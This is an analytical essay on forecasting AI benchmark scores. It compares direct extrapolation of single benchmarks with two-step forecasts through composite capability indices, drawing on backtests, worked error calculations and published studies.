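The flat ends of the curve also affect the difficulty estimates. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model has done well on them and most of the scores are on the flat start of the curve. Overestimating a benchmark's difficulty makes the forecast too low. Using an index gives a better estimate of how fast models are improving, but forecasters still have to guess where the steep part begins, which is the same problem that made direct extrapolation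 fail on ARC-AGI-3.

### One number per model and one shape for every curve

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model, and chose it for simplicity. To measure how much it misses, they compared predicted and actual scores using R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. R² averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. That is good for such a simple formula, but they had used these same scores to fit the curves, so predictions would probably be less accurate for a benchmark outside the collection.

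Individual predictions can still be far off. In Epoch AI's earlier data, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3-mini and Claude Opus 4.1 each had a setting with an index value of 138.6. At those settings, they scored 73%, 64% and 40% on OTIS Mock AIME. A forecast for "the best model" doesn't specify which developer's model that will be, and here the scores differed by up to 33 percentage points between developers.

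The second assumption is that every benchmark has the same S-curve, apart from its position and slope. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. It predicted scores about as well, with a typical error of roughly 10 percentage points for either shape.

We therefore can't tell from the data which shape is right, and the choice matters most for scores near 100%. If both shapes have the same steepness in the middle, the straight line reaches 100% at a point where the S-curve has only reached 88%. The choice of shape greatly affects forecasts of when a benchmark will saturate, but hardly affects forecasts of when it will pass 50%.

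### Which benchmarks count, and how often

An index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues removed a random part of the benchmarks, refitted the index and repeated this 100 times. The median pace was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64, so no small group of benchmarks seems to account for the trend.

This suggests that chance in the choice of benchmarks matters little, but it doesn't rule out a bias in the whole collection. Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and removing some at random leaves that lean in place. If developers work hardest on those fields, the index will rise faster than a more balanced one would.

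They also looked for signs that developers target particular benchmarks. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers report than on those they don't, a difference of two to three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size, so the difference could be due to chance.

New data can also change the scores of old models because each update refits everything together, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains. OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 in the earlier data and 147 in September 2026, although the model hadn't changed. Part of the shift may come from the newer practice of combining a model's settings. A forecaster should take the trend and the benchmark's curve from the same edition of the index, since a three-point mismatch can cause a large forecast error on a benchmark with a steep curve.

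Another weakness is that the index treats each benchmark as one measurement, however many questions it contains. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, has about 16,000 questions but contributes one score per model. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make it count about twice as much, without adding any information. The Bayesian version would probably also become too confident, because it would treat the two halves as separate evidence even where the same prompt or training data had affected both. Fitting individual questions would solve this, but for many benchmarks only the overall score is public.

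### Whether an index point is a unit of capability

The benchmark scores don't establish that the scale is linear, although according to Epoch AI it is, so that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Replacing every index value C with 2^(C/5), which turns each five-point gain into a doubling, and redrawing the benchmark curves to match would leave every predicted score unchanged. The only reason to prefer Epoch AI's scale to such alternatives is the assumption that all benchmarks share one S-curve, which the data support only loosely, as the test with straight lines showed.

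The objection doesn't affect scores read off a known index value, because any change of scale cancels out. It does affect forecasts that extend the trend, because a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another. o1-mini had an index value of 136.6 in September 2024, and GPT-5 had 150 eleven months later. A straight line through these two values reaches 166 in September 2026 on Epoch AI's scale, but only the equivalent of 155 if the line is drawn on the doubling scale. With the Tier 4 curve from above, 166 gives a forecast of 72% and 155 gives 26%.

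Astra's actual value was 166. That is a reason to extend trends on Epoch AI's scale, where the record has so far moved in a nearly straight line. A forecaster needs only that pattern, though it could stop holding. The pattern doesn't make one point on the scale a true unit of capability. Direct extrapolation faces the same objection, because drawing a straight line through logits is also a choice of scale.

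Another reply is that the index agrees with a measure that has natural units. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Ho and colleagues found that their capability values predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. Five index points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

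This shows that the index captures more than the quirks of its own benchmarks. It can't settle which units to use, because taking the logarithm is also a choice, and METR's tasks are mostly about software. Epoch AI's staff wrote in a comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that METR's results were not an input to the index, but Epoch AI has since added them, which makes the check harder to repeat.

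### A plain average instead

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that is a weighted average of benchmark scores. An average is easy to check and requires no assumption about curves, and adding new models doesn't change the scores of old ones. But every model has to be run on every benchmark, or someone has to estimate the missing scores.

An average score also rises more slowly as its benchmarks approach their maximum scores. As a model's ECI value rises from 140 to 150, 160 and 170, the equally weighted average of its expected scores on ARC-AGI and WeirdML goes from 32% to 66%, 86% and 94%. These equal steps in capability add 34 percentage points, then 20, then 8. Someone who extended the first gain in a straight line would expect 100% at an ECI value of about 160.

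Replacing saturated tests with harder ones prevents this, but it lowers every model's average and starts a new series. Such an average can still serve as the first step of a two-step forecast if the series is long enough and the forecaster accounts for the average's own S-curve. The ECI avoids most of these breaks because it estimates each new test's difficulty using the scores of models that were also run on the old tests.

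## Which route has forecast better when tested?

Pimpale and colleagues ran the most direct comparison in February 2025. They applied one-step and two-step methods to the same models and benchmarks, then checked the forecasts against later scores. The two-step methods, which forecast an intermediate measure first, had a smaller error in three of four comparisons. They did not test the ECI, which came later, but one of their two intermediate measures is closely related to it.

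### Predicting strong models from weak ones

That relative comes from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the scores of 77 openly available models on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, and computed the principal components of those scores. The first component, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. They then predicted a model's score p on some other task from its first three components:

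logit(p) ≈ α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃.

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's values on the components, and the fit estimates α and the three weights. With only the first component, the formula is the same S-curve as the index formula, with S₁ in place of the index value and β₁ as the slope.

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it on 47 models that used no more training compute than Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, and predicting the scores of 30 larger ones. The targets included tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent" because large models seemed to master them suddenly. Predictions from the components were much more accurate than predictions from training compute, probably because developers get very different results from the same amount of compute. Within a single family of models, though, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

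Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The curves matched the newer models' results well. This test is stronger evidence than an ordinary holdout because nobody could have adjusted the method to fit those results.

However, these tests cover only the second step of an index-based forecast. To predict Llama 3.1 405B's score on a task, Ruan and colleagues first needed its scores on standard benchmarks. An unbuilt model has no such scores, so a forecaster has to predict the component too.

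### Six methods on the same data

Pimpale and colleagues added that step. Their backtest used 38 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly released models. They predicted benchmark scores from either release date or training compute, whether directly, through the first principal component, or through an Elo rating. The Elo ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. A model's rating rises when it wins.

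Pimpale and colleagues backtested each method with an expanding window. They fitted it on the models released up to a certain date, forecast the scores of models released in the next period, then added those models to the data and repeated the process. The two-step methods used a straight line for the first step and an S-curve for the second.

The table shows the root-mean-square error (RMSE) for frontier models. RMSE is the typical size of an error, with large errors weighted more heavily. An RMSE of 0.125 corresponds to 12.5 percentage points.

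| Starting from | Directly to the score | Through the first component | Through Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| Training compute | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.197 |

In forecasts that started from release date, the component reduced the error by about a third and Elo reduced it by about a quarter. In forecasts that started from compute, the component reduced the error by 12%, while Elo increased it by 66%.

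The indirect route's advantage must come from estimating the trend more reliably with limited data. When a forecast starts from a release date, that date is the only information about the future model on either route, so with unlimited data a direct curve of the right shape should do at least as well. A component combines six benchmarks, so a lucky result on one of them matters less. As with the index, models that never set a record can also help to locate the curve.

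An intermediate measure such as Elo only helps if the forecaster can predict it well, and the one bad result probably comes from a failure at this first step. The curve from Elo to benchmark score is the same whether Elo is forecast from date or from compute, yet the error was twice as large with compute, so training compute must have predicted Elo poorly. This makes sense if users' votes depend heavily on style and helpfulness, which developers can improve after the main training run without much extra compute.

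### How far the backtest carries

Few of the 38 models were at the frontier when they came out, so one or two unusual models could change the ranking of the methods. The difference between 0.082 and 0.095 is especially weak evidence that the component is better than Elo.

The benchmarks were also similar to one another. They came from one leaderboard and consisted mostly of questions with short answers, whereas many newer benchmarks require a model to use tools over many steps. An average of six similar tests should predict each of them well, but it might do worse on a benchmark that depends on a different capability dimension.

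The component may also have included the benchmark being forecast. Pimpale and colleagues describe applying the analysis to a table of models and benchmarks, and their summary doesn't mention removing the target first. Leaving it in would make the component fit the target more closely than an index fits a benchmark outside it. It would not give the forecast any information about later models, as long as they computed the component from past models only, because they still had to forecast the component's later values from date or compute. Ruan and colleagues avoided the closer fit in their arithmetic tests by dropping GSM8K from the components.

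The biggest gap is that the backtest gives no separate result for benchmarks with few evaluations, where an index should help most. The backtest shows that a two-step forecast can be better even when the benchmark has a fair amount of data, but not how the advantage changes with less data.

### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast scores that were not yet known. They predicted Elo ratings from release dates, then benchmark scores from Elo, partly because Elo ratings were available for many leading commercial models. For January 2026, they forecast 54% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple set of tools and 87% with the best available setup. (The paper's introduction gives 55% and 85%.) On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the forecasts were 55% and 66%. For RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research engineering, they made a forecast only for a simple setup,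 predicting a score of 0.73 on a scale where 1 matches an expert.

The forecast for the best setup on SWE-bench Verified was too high. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* gives a best score of 74.5% in mid-2025 and reports that a survey forecast of 88% for the end of the year proved too high. The forecast of 54% for a simple setup was probably too low. *AI in 2025*, a review by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives 74% for both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 late that year, but it doesn't describe the setup, so better tools may explain part of the 20-point gap.

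On Cybench, by contrast, the best score exceeded the forecast. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes the benchmark as 40 professional-level tasks from four hacking competitions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a best score of 82% at the end of 2025, which is 16 points above the forecast for the best setup.

No RE-Bench result cleanly tests the forecast of 0.73, which was for a simple setup. Epoch AI found that the survey's median forecast was about right, but the survey asked about the best result by any system. A prediction-market version of the question, *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, also allows any tools and software around the model.

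For the best setups, one score forecast was too high and the other too low, even though both used the same Elo trend. A model with a higher Elo rating should score higher on both benchmarks, so an error in the Elo forecast would have pushed both score forecasts in the same direction. At least one of the errors must therefore have come from the second step, where the forecaster converts the Elo rating into a benchmark score.

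Faulty tests may explain part of the forecast error on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 84%, so even a perfect programmer might fall short of the 87% forecast. A higher score is still possible, because a solution might happen to match what a faulty test expects, and OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training.

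Even code that validly passes the tests may not be good enough to use. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog cites a METR study in which the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. This matters to anyone who reads the score as a measure of useful work, though it doesn't change whether the score forecast was right.

The Cybench error may reflect unusually fast progress in one field, cybersecurity. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that the score on OpenAI's set of professional hacking tasks rose from 23% for o1 to 58% for o3. The shift to reasoning models, which Pimpale and colleagues had warned about, may also have contributed.

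Human forecasters made similar errors. On the two benchmarks where a comparison is possible, the survey's median forecasts were 88% for SWE-bench Verified and 62% for Cybench, close to the two-step method's 87% and 66%. The survey also came within a point on FrontierMath (40%, against a result of 40.7%), but was almost 13 points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks. The survey had 413 participants, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, so its medians are a reasonable standard of comparison. Pimpale and colleagues published no direct forecasts for the same dates, so we can't tell from the outcomes which route would have done better.

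### The index after September 2024

Ho and colleagues tested the first step of an index-based forecast by extending the trend in the best capability values forward from the start of September 2024. The extended trend fell slightly below the actual values over the following year. They deliberately chose a date close to the worst case, because the first reasoning models appeared that month and every later record in the test came from one.

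Suppose a forecaster had instead started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 1.81 units in June 2024, and used the earlier pace of 0.352 units a year that Ho and colleagues later estimated. The forecast for the best model of August 2025 would have been 2.22 units. GPT-5 reached 2.65, about 10 ECI points higher. If the forecaster had predicted a benchmark score of 50%, the actual score would have been 90% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and 69% on WeirdML. This reconstruction is pessimistic because the line that Ho and colleagues actually fitted was probably steeper.

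Direct extrapolation would have had the same problem. On OTIS Mock AIME, a straight line in logits through the best scores of March 2023 and July 2024 (1% and 10%) gives 44% for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 91%. Two points are a weak basis for a trend, but a longer series ending before September 2024 would also have included no reasoning models.

Ho and colleagues also looked for a date when progress sped up by fitting two straight lines joined at a breakpoint. The best-fitting breakpoint was April 2024, with a pace of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after it, or about 8 and 16 ECI points a year. This 1.95-fold increase was just under the twofold threshold they had set for detecting an acceleration.

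When Ho and colleagues ran this method on simulated data with steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in some conditions. The 2024 break is more believable than that rate suggests because METR's time horizons also began to grow faster that year. But its date is uncertain, and Ho and colleagues note in a later summary that real accelerations could be more gradual than a single break. If the estimated date is right, reasoning models can't be the whole explanation, because the first ones came several months later.

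A forecaster has to choose which pace to extend. The overall figure of 0.55 units a year combines the slower and faster periods. Starting from GPT-5's index value of 150 in August 2025, it gives about 164 for September 2026, while the pace since the break gives about 168. GPT-6 Astra's actual value was 166, so both forecasts were good, each missing by about 2 points.

None of this tests the conversion from index to score. Epoch AI fits its published curves to all the scores it has today, so a fair backtest would have to refit both the index and the curve using only scores available on the forecast date.

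### Tests from 2026

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used Artificial Analysis scores for 96 combinations of model and reasoning setting, all tested on the same twelve benchmarks. Zhu held out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores either from the other eleven or from release timing and model scale alone. The main targets were four benchmarks based on paid work or tool use.

Predicting a model's benchmark score from timing and scale gave an RMSE of 0.741 standard deviations of the scores, while predicting it from a plain average of the other benchmarks gave 0.474. Using three statistical factors instead of one average reduced the error slightly further, to 0.433. So a general index predicts a model's score on another benchmark much better than the model's release date does.

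But Zhu's test used a single snapshot from July 2026 and did not forecast later models. The index had an advantage because it used each model's scores on eleven other benchmarks. In a real forecast, the index value also has to be predicted from a trend over time, which removes much of that advantage. The result supports the second step of the index route but does not show that the whole route is better.

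Zhu's first factor alone had an RMSE of 0.950, worse than using timing and scale, which seems to contradict the success of the first component in the earlier backtest. The results probably differ because Zhu's method divides what the benchmarks share among three correlated factors, so the first isn't a general index. Pimpale and colleagues used the first principal component, which is much closer to an average of all the scores. A forecaster who wants a single index should therefore check what it includes, since the "first factor" of an analysis with several factors may leave out much of what the benchmarks have in common.

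*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits S-curves that relate training compute to benchmark score for openly released models in one period, then compares them with curves for the next. This can show whether the direct relationship stays stable over time, but it doesn't include an index-based forecast.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests a different kind of two-step forecast, which follows models during training instead of comparing finished ones. An S-curve fitted to scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from the first 80,000 training steps matched those scores well but was 11 percentage points too high at 1.4 million steps. In a separate test on AIME, a mathematics competition, the forecast of a smoother proxy measure was almost exactly right. This fits the idea that smoother quantities are easier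 to extrapolate, but it is only indirect evidence about release dates, because all the checkpoints in a training run share the same model and training method.

The February 2025 backtest remains the main head-to-head evidence. It favours the two-step route for benchmarks like the ones it used, if the intermediate measure is itself predictable. Repeating it on newer benchmarks would require stable versions of the tests. Costa (2026) argues in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that a dated forecast is always a claim about a particular version of a benchmark and the way evaluators run it. Costa compared six systems' scores on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The difference between the two scores looked roughly constant across systems in logits, but not in percentages. A forecaster could adjust for a constant difference when joining the two series, but six systems are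 too few to show that the same adjustment would work for later models.

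## When few models have been evaluated on a benchmark, which forecast should be trusted?

None of the backtests above reports separate results for benchmarks with few evaluations, so we have to choose between the two methods by reasoning about where their errors come from. Ho and colleagues outline this reasoning in footnote 11 of their paper. Forecasters can use the index trend for such benchmarks, but checking that multidimensionality isn't a major issue is especially important. If it is, extrapolating the benchmark's own data may be more valuable.

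Scarce data are the reason to forecast from the composite index rather than the single benchmark, but the index is no longer the better choice when there is a second capability dimension.

### Where the errors come from

Suppose that a benchmark depends on general capability and on one other skill:

logit(score) = α(C − D) + γS + noise.

The first term is the index formula. S is a model's level of the second skill, and γ is the benchmark's loading on it. Let the index rise by g points a year and the second skill by h units a year.

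Direct extrapolation plots the logits against release dates. The true line rises by αg + γh a year, so it includes progress in both skills, even if the forecaster has never heard of the second one. The trouble is sampling error. Models released in the same month differ in capability, and every score has some noise, so a handful of models can easily give a line that is too steep or too flat. If τ is the typical distance of a model's index value from the trend, and σ is the benchmark's noise in logits, the standard error of the slope is

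√(α²τ² + σ²) / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)².

An index-based forecast plots the same logits against the models' index values, then multiplies the slope of that line by g, which comes from many other models. This removes τ from the error, because the forecaster knows which of the tested models were ahead of the trend and which were behind it. The standard error becomes

√(g²σ² / Σ(Cᵢ − C̄)² + α² × SE(g)²),

where the second term reflects doubt about the pace of the index itself.

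In exchange, the forecast may be biased. If S rises by λ units per index point among the tested models, the fitted slope is α + γλ and the forecast rises by (α + γλ)g a year. The benchmark's logit will actually rise by αg + γh, so

bias = γ(λg − h).

The bias is zero if the second skill keeps varying with general capability as it did among the tested models. A constant offset also adds no bias, because a fixed γS only shifts the curve sideways, and the estimate of D accounts for the shift. A benchmark can therefore depend heavily on a second skill and still follow the index well.

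Direct extrapolation can also be wrong about S, because it assumes that h will stay at its past value. If developers start working on the second skill next month, neither line will show the change in advance.

### An invented benchmark with 5 models, then 20

The following numbers are invented but close to real ones. The benchmark's slope is 0.15 logits per index point, about halfway between Epoch AI's slopes for WeirdML and ARC-AGI. The index rises by 15 points a year, with a standard error of 1. Models scatter by 3 points around that trend, the benchmark's noise is 0.3 logits, and the index values are known exactly. The tested models came out at even intervals over one year.

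With five models, Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² is 0.625. Capability scatter contributes 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 logits and noise contributes 0.3, which combine in quadrature to 0.54. Dividing by √0.625 gives a standard error of 0.68 logits a year for direct extrapolation.

For the index route, the spread of the index values, Σ(Cᵢ − C̄)², is about 177. The trend accounts for 141 of this and the scatter for 36. The first part of the error is 15 × 0.3 / √177 = 0.34. The second, from the pace of the index, is 0.15 × 1 = 0.15. Combined in quadrature, they come to 0.37.

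A biased forecast has a typical error of √(SE² + bias²). Direct extrapolation is therefore better only if the index route's bias exceeds √(0.68² − 0.37²), or about 0.58 logits a year. The table shows the same calculation for other samples.

| Models tested | Standard error, direct | Standard error, index | Bias above which direct is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 over one year | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
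| 5 over one year | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 10 over one year | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 20 over one year | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 5 over two years | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

For a given bias in the index-based forecast, evaluating more models favours direct extrapolation. If the bias is 0.45 logits a year, direct extrapolation is better with 20 models, but the index-based forecast is more accurate with five. Extra models reduce the sampling error of both methods, but they reduce it more for direct extrapolation, which starts with more. The error of the index-based forecast can't fall below 0.15, however many models are evaluated on the benchmark, because the pace of the index stays uncertain. With around 120 models in the year, direct extrapolation would be better even if the index-based forecast had no bias.

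The last row shows that the number of models alone is a poor measure of the amount of data. Direct extrapolation is more competitive with five models spread over two years than with 20 models released within one year.

General capability rises by 15 index points a year, and each point adds 0.15 logits, so the expected rise is 2.25 logits a year. A bias at the threshold of 0.58 logits a year is about a quarter of that, or nearly four index points a year. Near a score of 50%, this bias amounts to 14 percentage points after one year.

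### Which assumptions matter

The benchmark's slope hardly affects the threshold when the threshold is expressed in index points. With five models, the threshold is 4.2 points a year at WeirdML's slope and 3.8 at ARC-AGI's. Greater uncertainty about the index trend also has little effect on the threshold. Raising the trend's standard error to 1.5 points a year, which is closer to what Epoch AI's published interval of 13 to 18 implies, lowers the threshold for five models from 0.58 to 0.55 logits.

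The models' scatter around the trend line matters far more. The 13 reasoning models that set index records in Epoch AI's data lie only about 1.2 points from the line, compared with the 3 assumed above. If evaluators had run the benchmark on five models like these, the standard error would be 0.44 for direct extrapolation and 0.40 for the index route, and a bias of just 0.19 in the index route would cancel its advantage. For a model exactly on the trend, knowing its index value adds nothing to knowing its release date. So when only record-setting models have been evaluated on the benchmark, the two forecasts are about equally precise, and a forecaster has less reason to accept bias in the index forecast.

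The index helps most when the tested models differ in capability but not in age, which often happens when a benchmark is new. OpenAI released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano within two weeks in March 2026, and Epoch AI gives them index values of 156.5, 149.3 and 146.3. Three scores so close together in time are practically useless for estimating a trend over time. Fitting them against the index instead, with the same noise as before, gives an estimate of the yearly rise with a standard error of 0.63. That is imprecise, but slightly better than direct extrapolation from five models spread over a year.

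The choice of models can also distort the direct line. Suppose a benchmark's only scores came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3, released between May 2024 and April 2025. The first models on this list don't reason at length, but the last one does. The index values of these five rise by about 17 points a year, while Epoch AI puts the trend at 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. A direct forecast would assume that the 17-point rate continues. At 0.15 logits a point, the excess over 14 adds about half a logit a year, which is nearly as much as the bias that would rule out the index.

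### How large the bias might be

A steady rise in S distorts the forecast less than its size suggests. If this rise took place over the year in which the five models came out, most of it coincided with the rise in the index, so the fitted slope captures about 80% of it. The remaining 20% reaches the threshold of 0.58 only if the second skill adds about 2.8 logits a year, which is more than general capability adds. With 20 models, 1.1 logits a year would be enough.

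A larger bias requires a different pattern. The tested models may specialise, so that those with high index values are relatively weak in S even though S is improving over time. The fitted slope is then too low, while a line fitted against release date still shows the improvement. Alternatively, the trend in S may change after the models are tested. Direct extrapolation then has no advantage at first, but it starts to adjust as soon as newer models are tested on the benchmark.

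AI progress seems to vary in speed between fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that the recent speed-up may not extend beyond programming and mathematics. If it doesn't, an index driven by those two fields could overestimate progress on a benchmark in another field, such as legal writing.

In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra's mathematics index was four points above its general index, and its software engineering index was two points below. If these gaps had opened within a single year, the four-point gap would be roughly the threshold for five models, and the two-point gap roughly the threshold for 20. But the figures cover only one model, and they don't show when the gaps opened or whether they will keep growing.

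A forecaster with only a few scores can't reliably measure the bias by comparing the two forecasts. In the five-model example, the difference between the two estimated slopes has a standard error of 0.61 logits a year, slightly more than the threshold, so a bias just large enough to matter would usually look like chance. The forecaster needs other evidence, such as results from older benchmarks that test the same skill.

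A composite index is the better default for a benchmark with five or so scores, especially if the tested models vary widely in capability. To overrule it, a forecaster would need a specific reason to expect the benchmark's progress to differ from the index's by a quarter or more. It isn't enough that the benchmark tests an unusual skill, because that skill may still improve at the usual pace.

### When all the scores are close to zero

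New benchmarks are often very hard, and that weakens the index route in a way the example leaves out. Suppose one model with an index value of 155 has taken a benchmark and scored 2%. Its logit is −3.9, which fixes the product α(C − D) but neither α nor D. A forecaster can borrow a slope from other benchmarks, but the answer then depends heavily on which one:

| Borrowed slope | Implied difficulty | Time until the record reaches 50% | Forecast after one year |
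|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 (ARC-AGI) | 174 | 16 months | 28% |
| 0.15 | 181 | 22 months | 14% |
| 0.08 (WeirdML) | 204 | 3.5 years | 6% |

(The last two columns assume that this model holds the record and that the index rises by 14 points a year.)

A second score doesn't necessarily help, because the whole forecast can depend on a single problem. If the benchmark has 50 problems, a score of 2% means one problem solved. If another model, three index points higher, also solves one, the implied slope is zero and no finite difficulty fits. If it solves two, the slope is 0.24 and the difficulty is about 171.

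Errors of this kind probably explain the overestimated difficulties mentioned earlier, because low scores limit how easy a benchmark can be but not how hard. If its difficulty were far below the tested models' capabilities, they would solve many of the problems. If every model scores exactly zero, each higher difficulty fits slightly better than the last, and only the fit's built-in weighting towards moderate values stops the estimate from rising indefinitely. Pulling the slope towards typical values adds to the error on benchmarks that are in fact steep, because a shallower curve through the same low scores reaches 50% later. On benchmarks with an unusually shallow curve, it would have the opposite effect.

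Zeros on short tests are especially misleading. A model that can solve 10% of a certain kind of problem will score zero on a 20-problem test about one time in eight. Epoch AI replaces a zero with 0.1% before fitting, because its statistical method can't handle exact zeros. The logits of 10% and 0.1% differ by 4.7, which a naive conversion with a slope of 0.15 would turn into 31 index points, or more than two years of progress. The full method allows for noise, so the error should be smaller, but a benchmark with three such scores has little data to correct it.

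Epoch AI requires each model to have four scores between 10% and 90%. This makes the model's index value more reliable, but it doesn't make a new benchmark's difficulty easier to estimate, because the rule applies to models. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including those near zero.

A forecaster therefore has to ask how many of the scores are informative. In the simple model that *A benchmark is a sensor* applies to the private part of FrontierMath Tier 4, a score of 50% implies an index value of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. It would then take about 28 scores of 95% to estimate the curve as precisely as one score of 50%. The model assumes the same noise at every score, which, according to the post, exaggerates the noise near 0% and 100%. Under Epoch AI's assumption that noise shrinks there, about five such scores would be enough.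 The same holds for scores of 5%.

The high estimate was also wrong by much more than its error bar. Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 with an index value of 166, not 176 or more. *A benchmark is a sensor* recommends taking its curves "with a huge grain of salt", and repairs to faulty problems probably explain part of the gap. Still, the error illustrates that an error bar calculated from noise alone doesn't account for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape.

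Direct extrapolation is unreliable when few models have been evaluated, as ARC-AGI-3 showed, and so is a slope borrowed from another benchmark. Half a year of index progress at ARC-AGI's slope would have given a forecast of about 2% on ARC-AGI-3, no better than the forecast using Tier 4's slope. When every score is close to zero, a forecaster has good reason to prefer a very wide range to a precise number, whichever method is used.

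### When the scores come from one developer

The constant offset in the algebra above is harmless only if the future model has the same offset as the tested ones. If all the scores on a new benchmark come from one developer's models, D absorbs that developer's particular strengths, and the forecast is wrong for other developers' models.

This error can be large. In the earlier example from OTIS Mock AIME, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.4 logits higher than Claude Opus 4.1 at the same index value, so a curve drawn through Gemini's score would have been 1.4 logits too high for Claude. That is over twice the yearly bias that would be enough to favour direct extrapolation with five models.

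The index trend has a similar weakness. Of the 13 reasoning models that set records in Epoch AI's data, ten came from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic. The Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, was the most recent of them when Epoch AI collected the data. By June 2026, a forecaster who had fitted a benchmark's curve to OpenAI models would have been applying it to another developer's model. Direct extrapolation has the same problem if one developer set all the earlier records, so this is a reason to widen both forecasts.

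Developers also choose which results to publish. Epoch AI acknowledges that the scores developers report may be cherry-picked, and tries to offset this by running benchmarks itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which include unflattering results. If a benchmark has only three scores, all of them may come from developers. In that case, the missing scores are probably lower, which makes the benchmark look easier than it is.

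Direct extrapolation can use some scores that an index-based forecast can't. Ho and colleagues left out systems heavily optimised for one benchmark, such as the many specialised tools built around models for SWE-bench Verified. People rarely run these systems on other benchmarks, so they have no reliable index value. Direct extrapolation can still include their scores, provided that the forecast is about the same kind of system.

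### When the index itself is uncertain

The example also assumed that the index values are known exactly, but they are least certain for the newest models, which are usually the ones evaluated on a new, hard benchmark. In Epoch AI's data, the 90% interval is 3.6 points wide for GPT-5 Pro, 5.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 6.4 for Claude Fable 5. Part of this increase in width is an artefact of the scale. GPT-5 is one of the scale's two fixed points, so the scores of models close to it appear more precise.

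The main cause, at least in Anthropic's version of the index, is a shortage of hard benchmarks. This version, described in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks were below the new model's level, and too few were near it to measure the model precisely. Anthropic worried most about the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could have raised or lowered the model's index value.

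Sparse data on the most capable models also make the recent trend uncertain. Anthropic compared the pace of progress before and after a possible break in the trend, using three possible dates for the break. The later pace was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as the earlier one, depending on the date. Anthropic noted that few of its models had advanced the frontier and that it didn't know whether the faster pace would last.

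A forecaster who had projected a new, steeper trend from Claude Mythos Preview alone would have had very little evidence for it. A comment under the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's later analysis, in which a line through eight frontier models rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, but the following release, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1.0 above it. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.15, a gap of 5.8 points is the difference between scoring 50% and 70%. Opus 4.7 doesn't prove that the old pace had returned, because it was less capable than Mythos Preview and so didn't advance the frontier.

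The choice of index also matters. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, couldn't get a clear explanation of why Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch AI's. If he is right, forecasts from the two indices would be biased differently on the same new benchmark.

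This uncertainty damages a forecast less than the width of the intervals suggests, because some of the errors cancel. If all the tested models' values are three points too high, the estimated difficulty is also three points too high, and the predicted scores don't change. If the scale is stretched at the top, the trend looks too fast and the benchmark's curve too shallow by the same proportion, so these errors cancel too. Only errors that differ from model to model do much harm, because they weaken the measured relationship between index and score. With independent errors of two points in the five-model example, the fitted slope would be about 8% too low. This would reduce a yearly rise of 2.25 logits by roughly 0.19, well below the 0.58 that would make direct extrapolation preferable.

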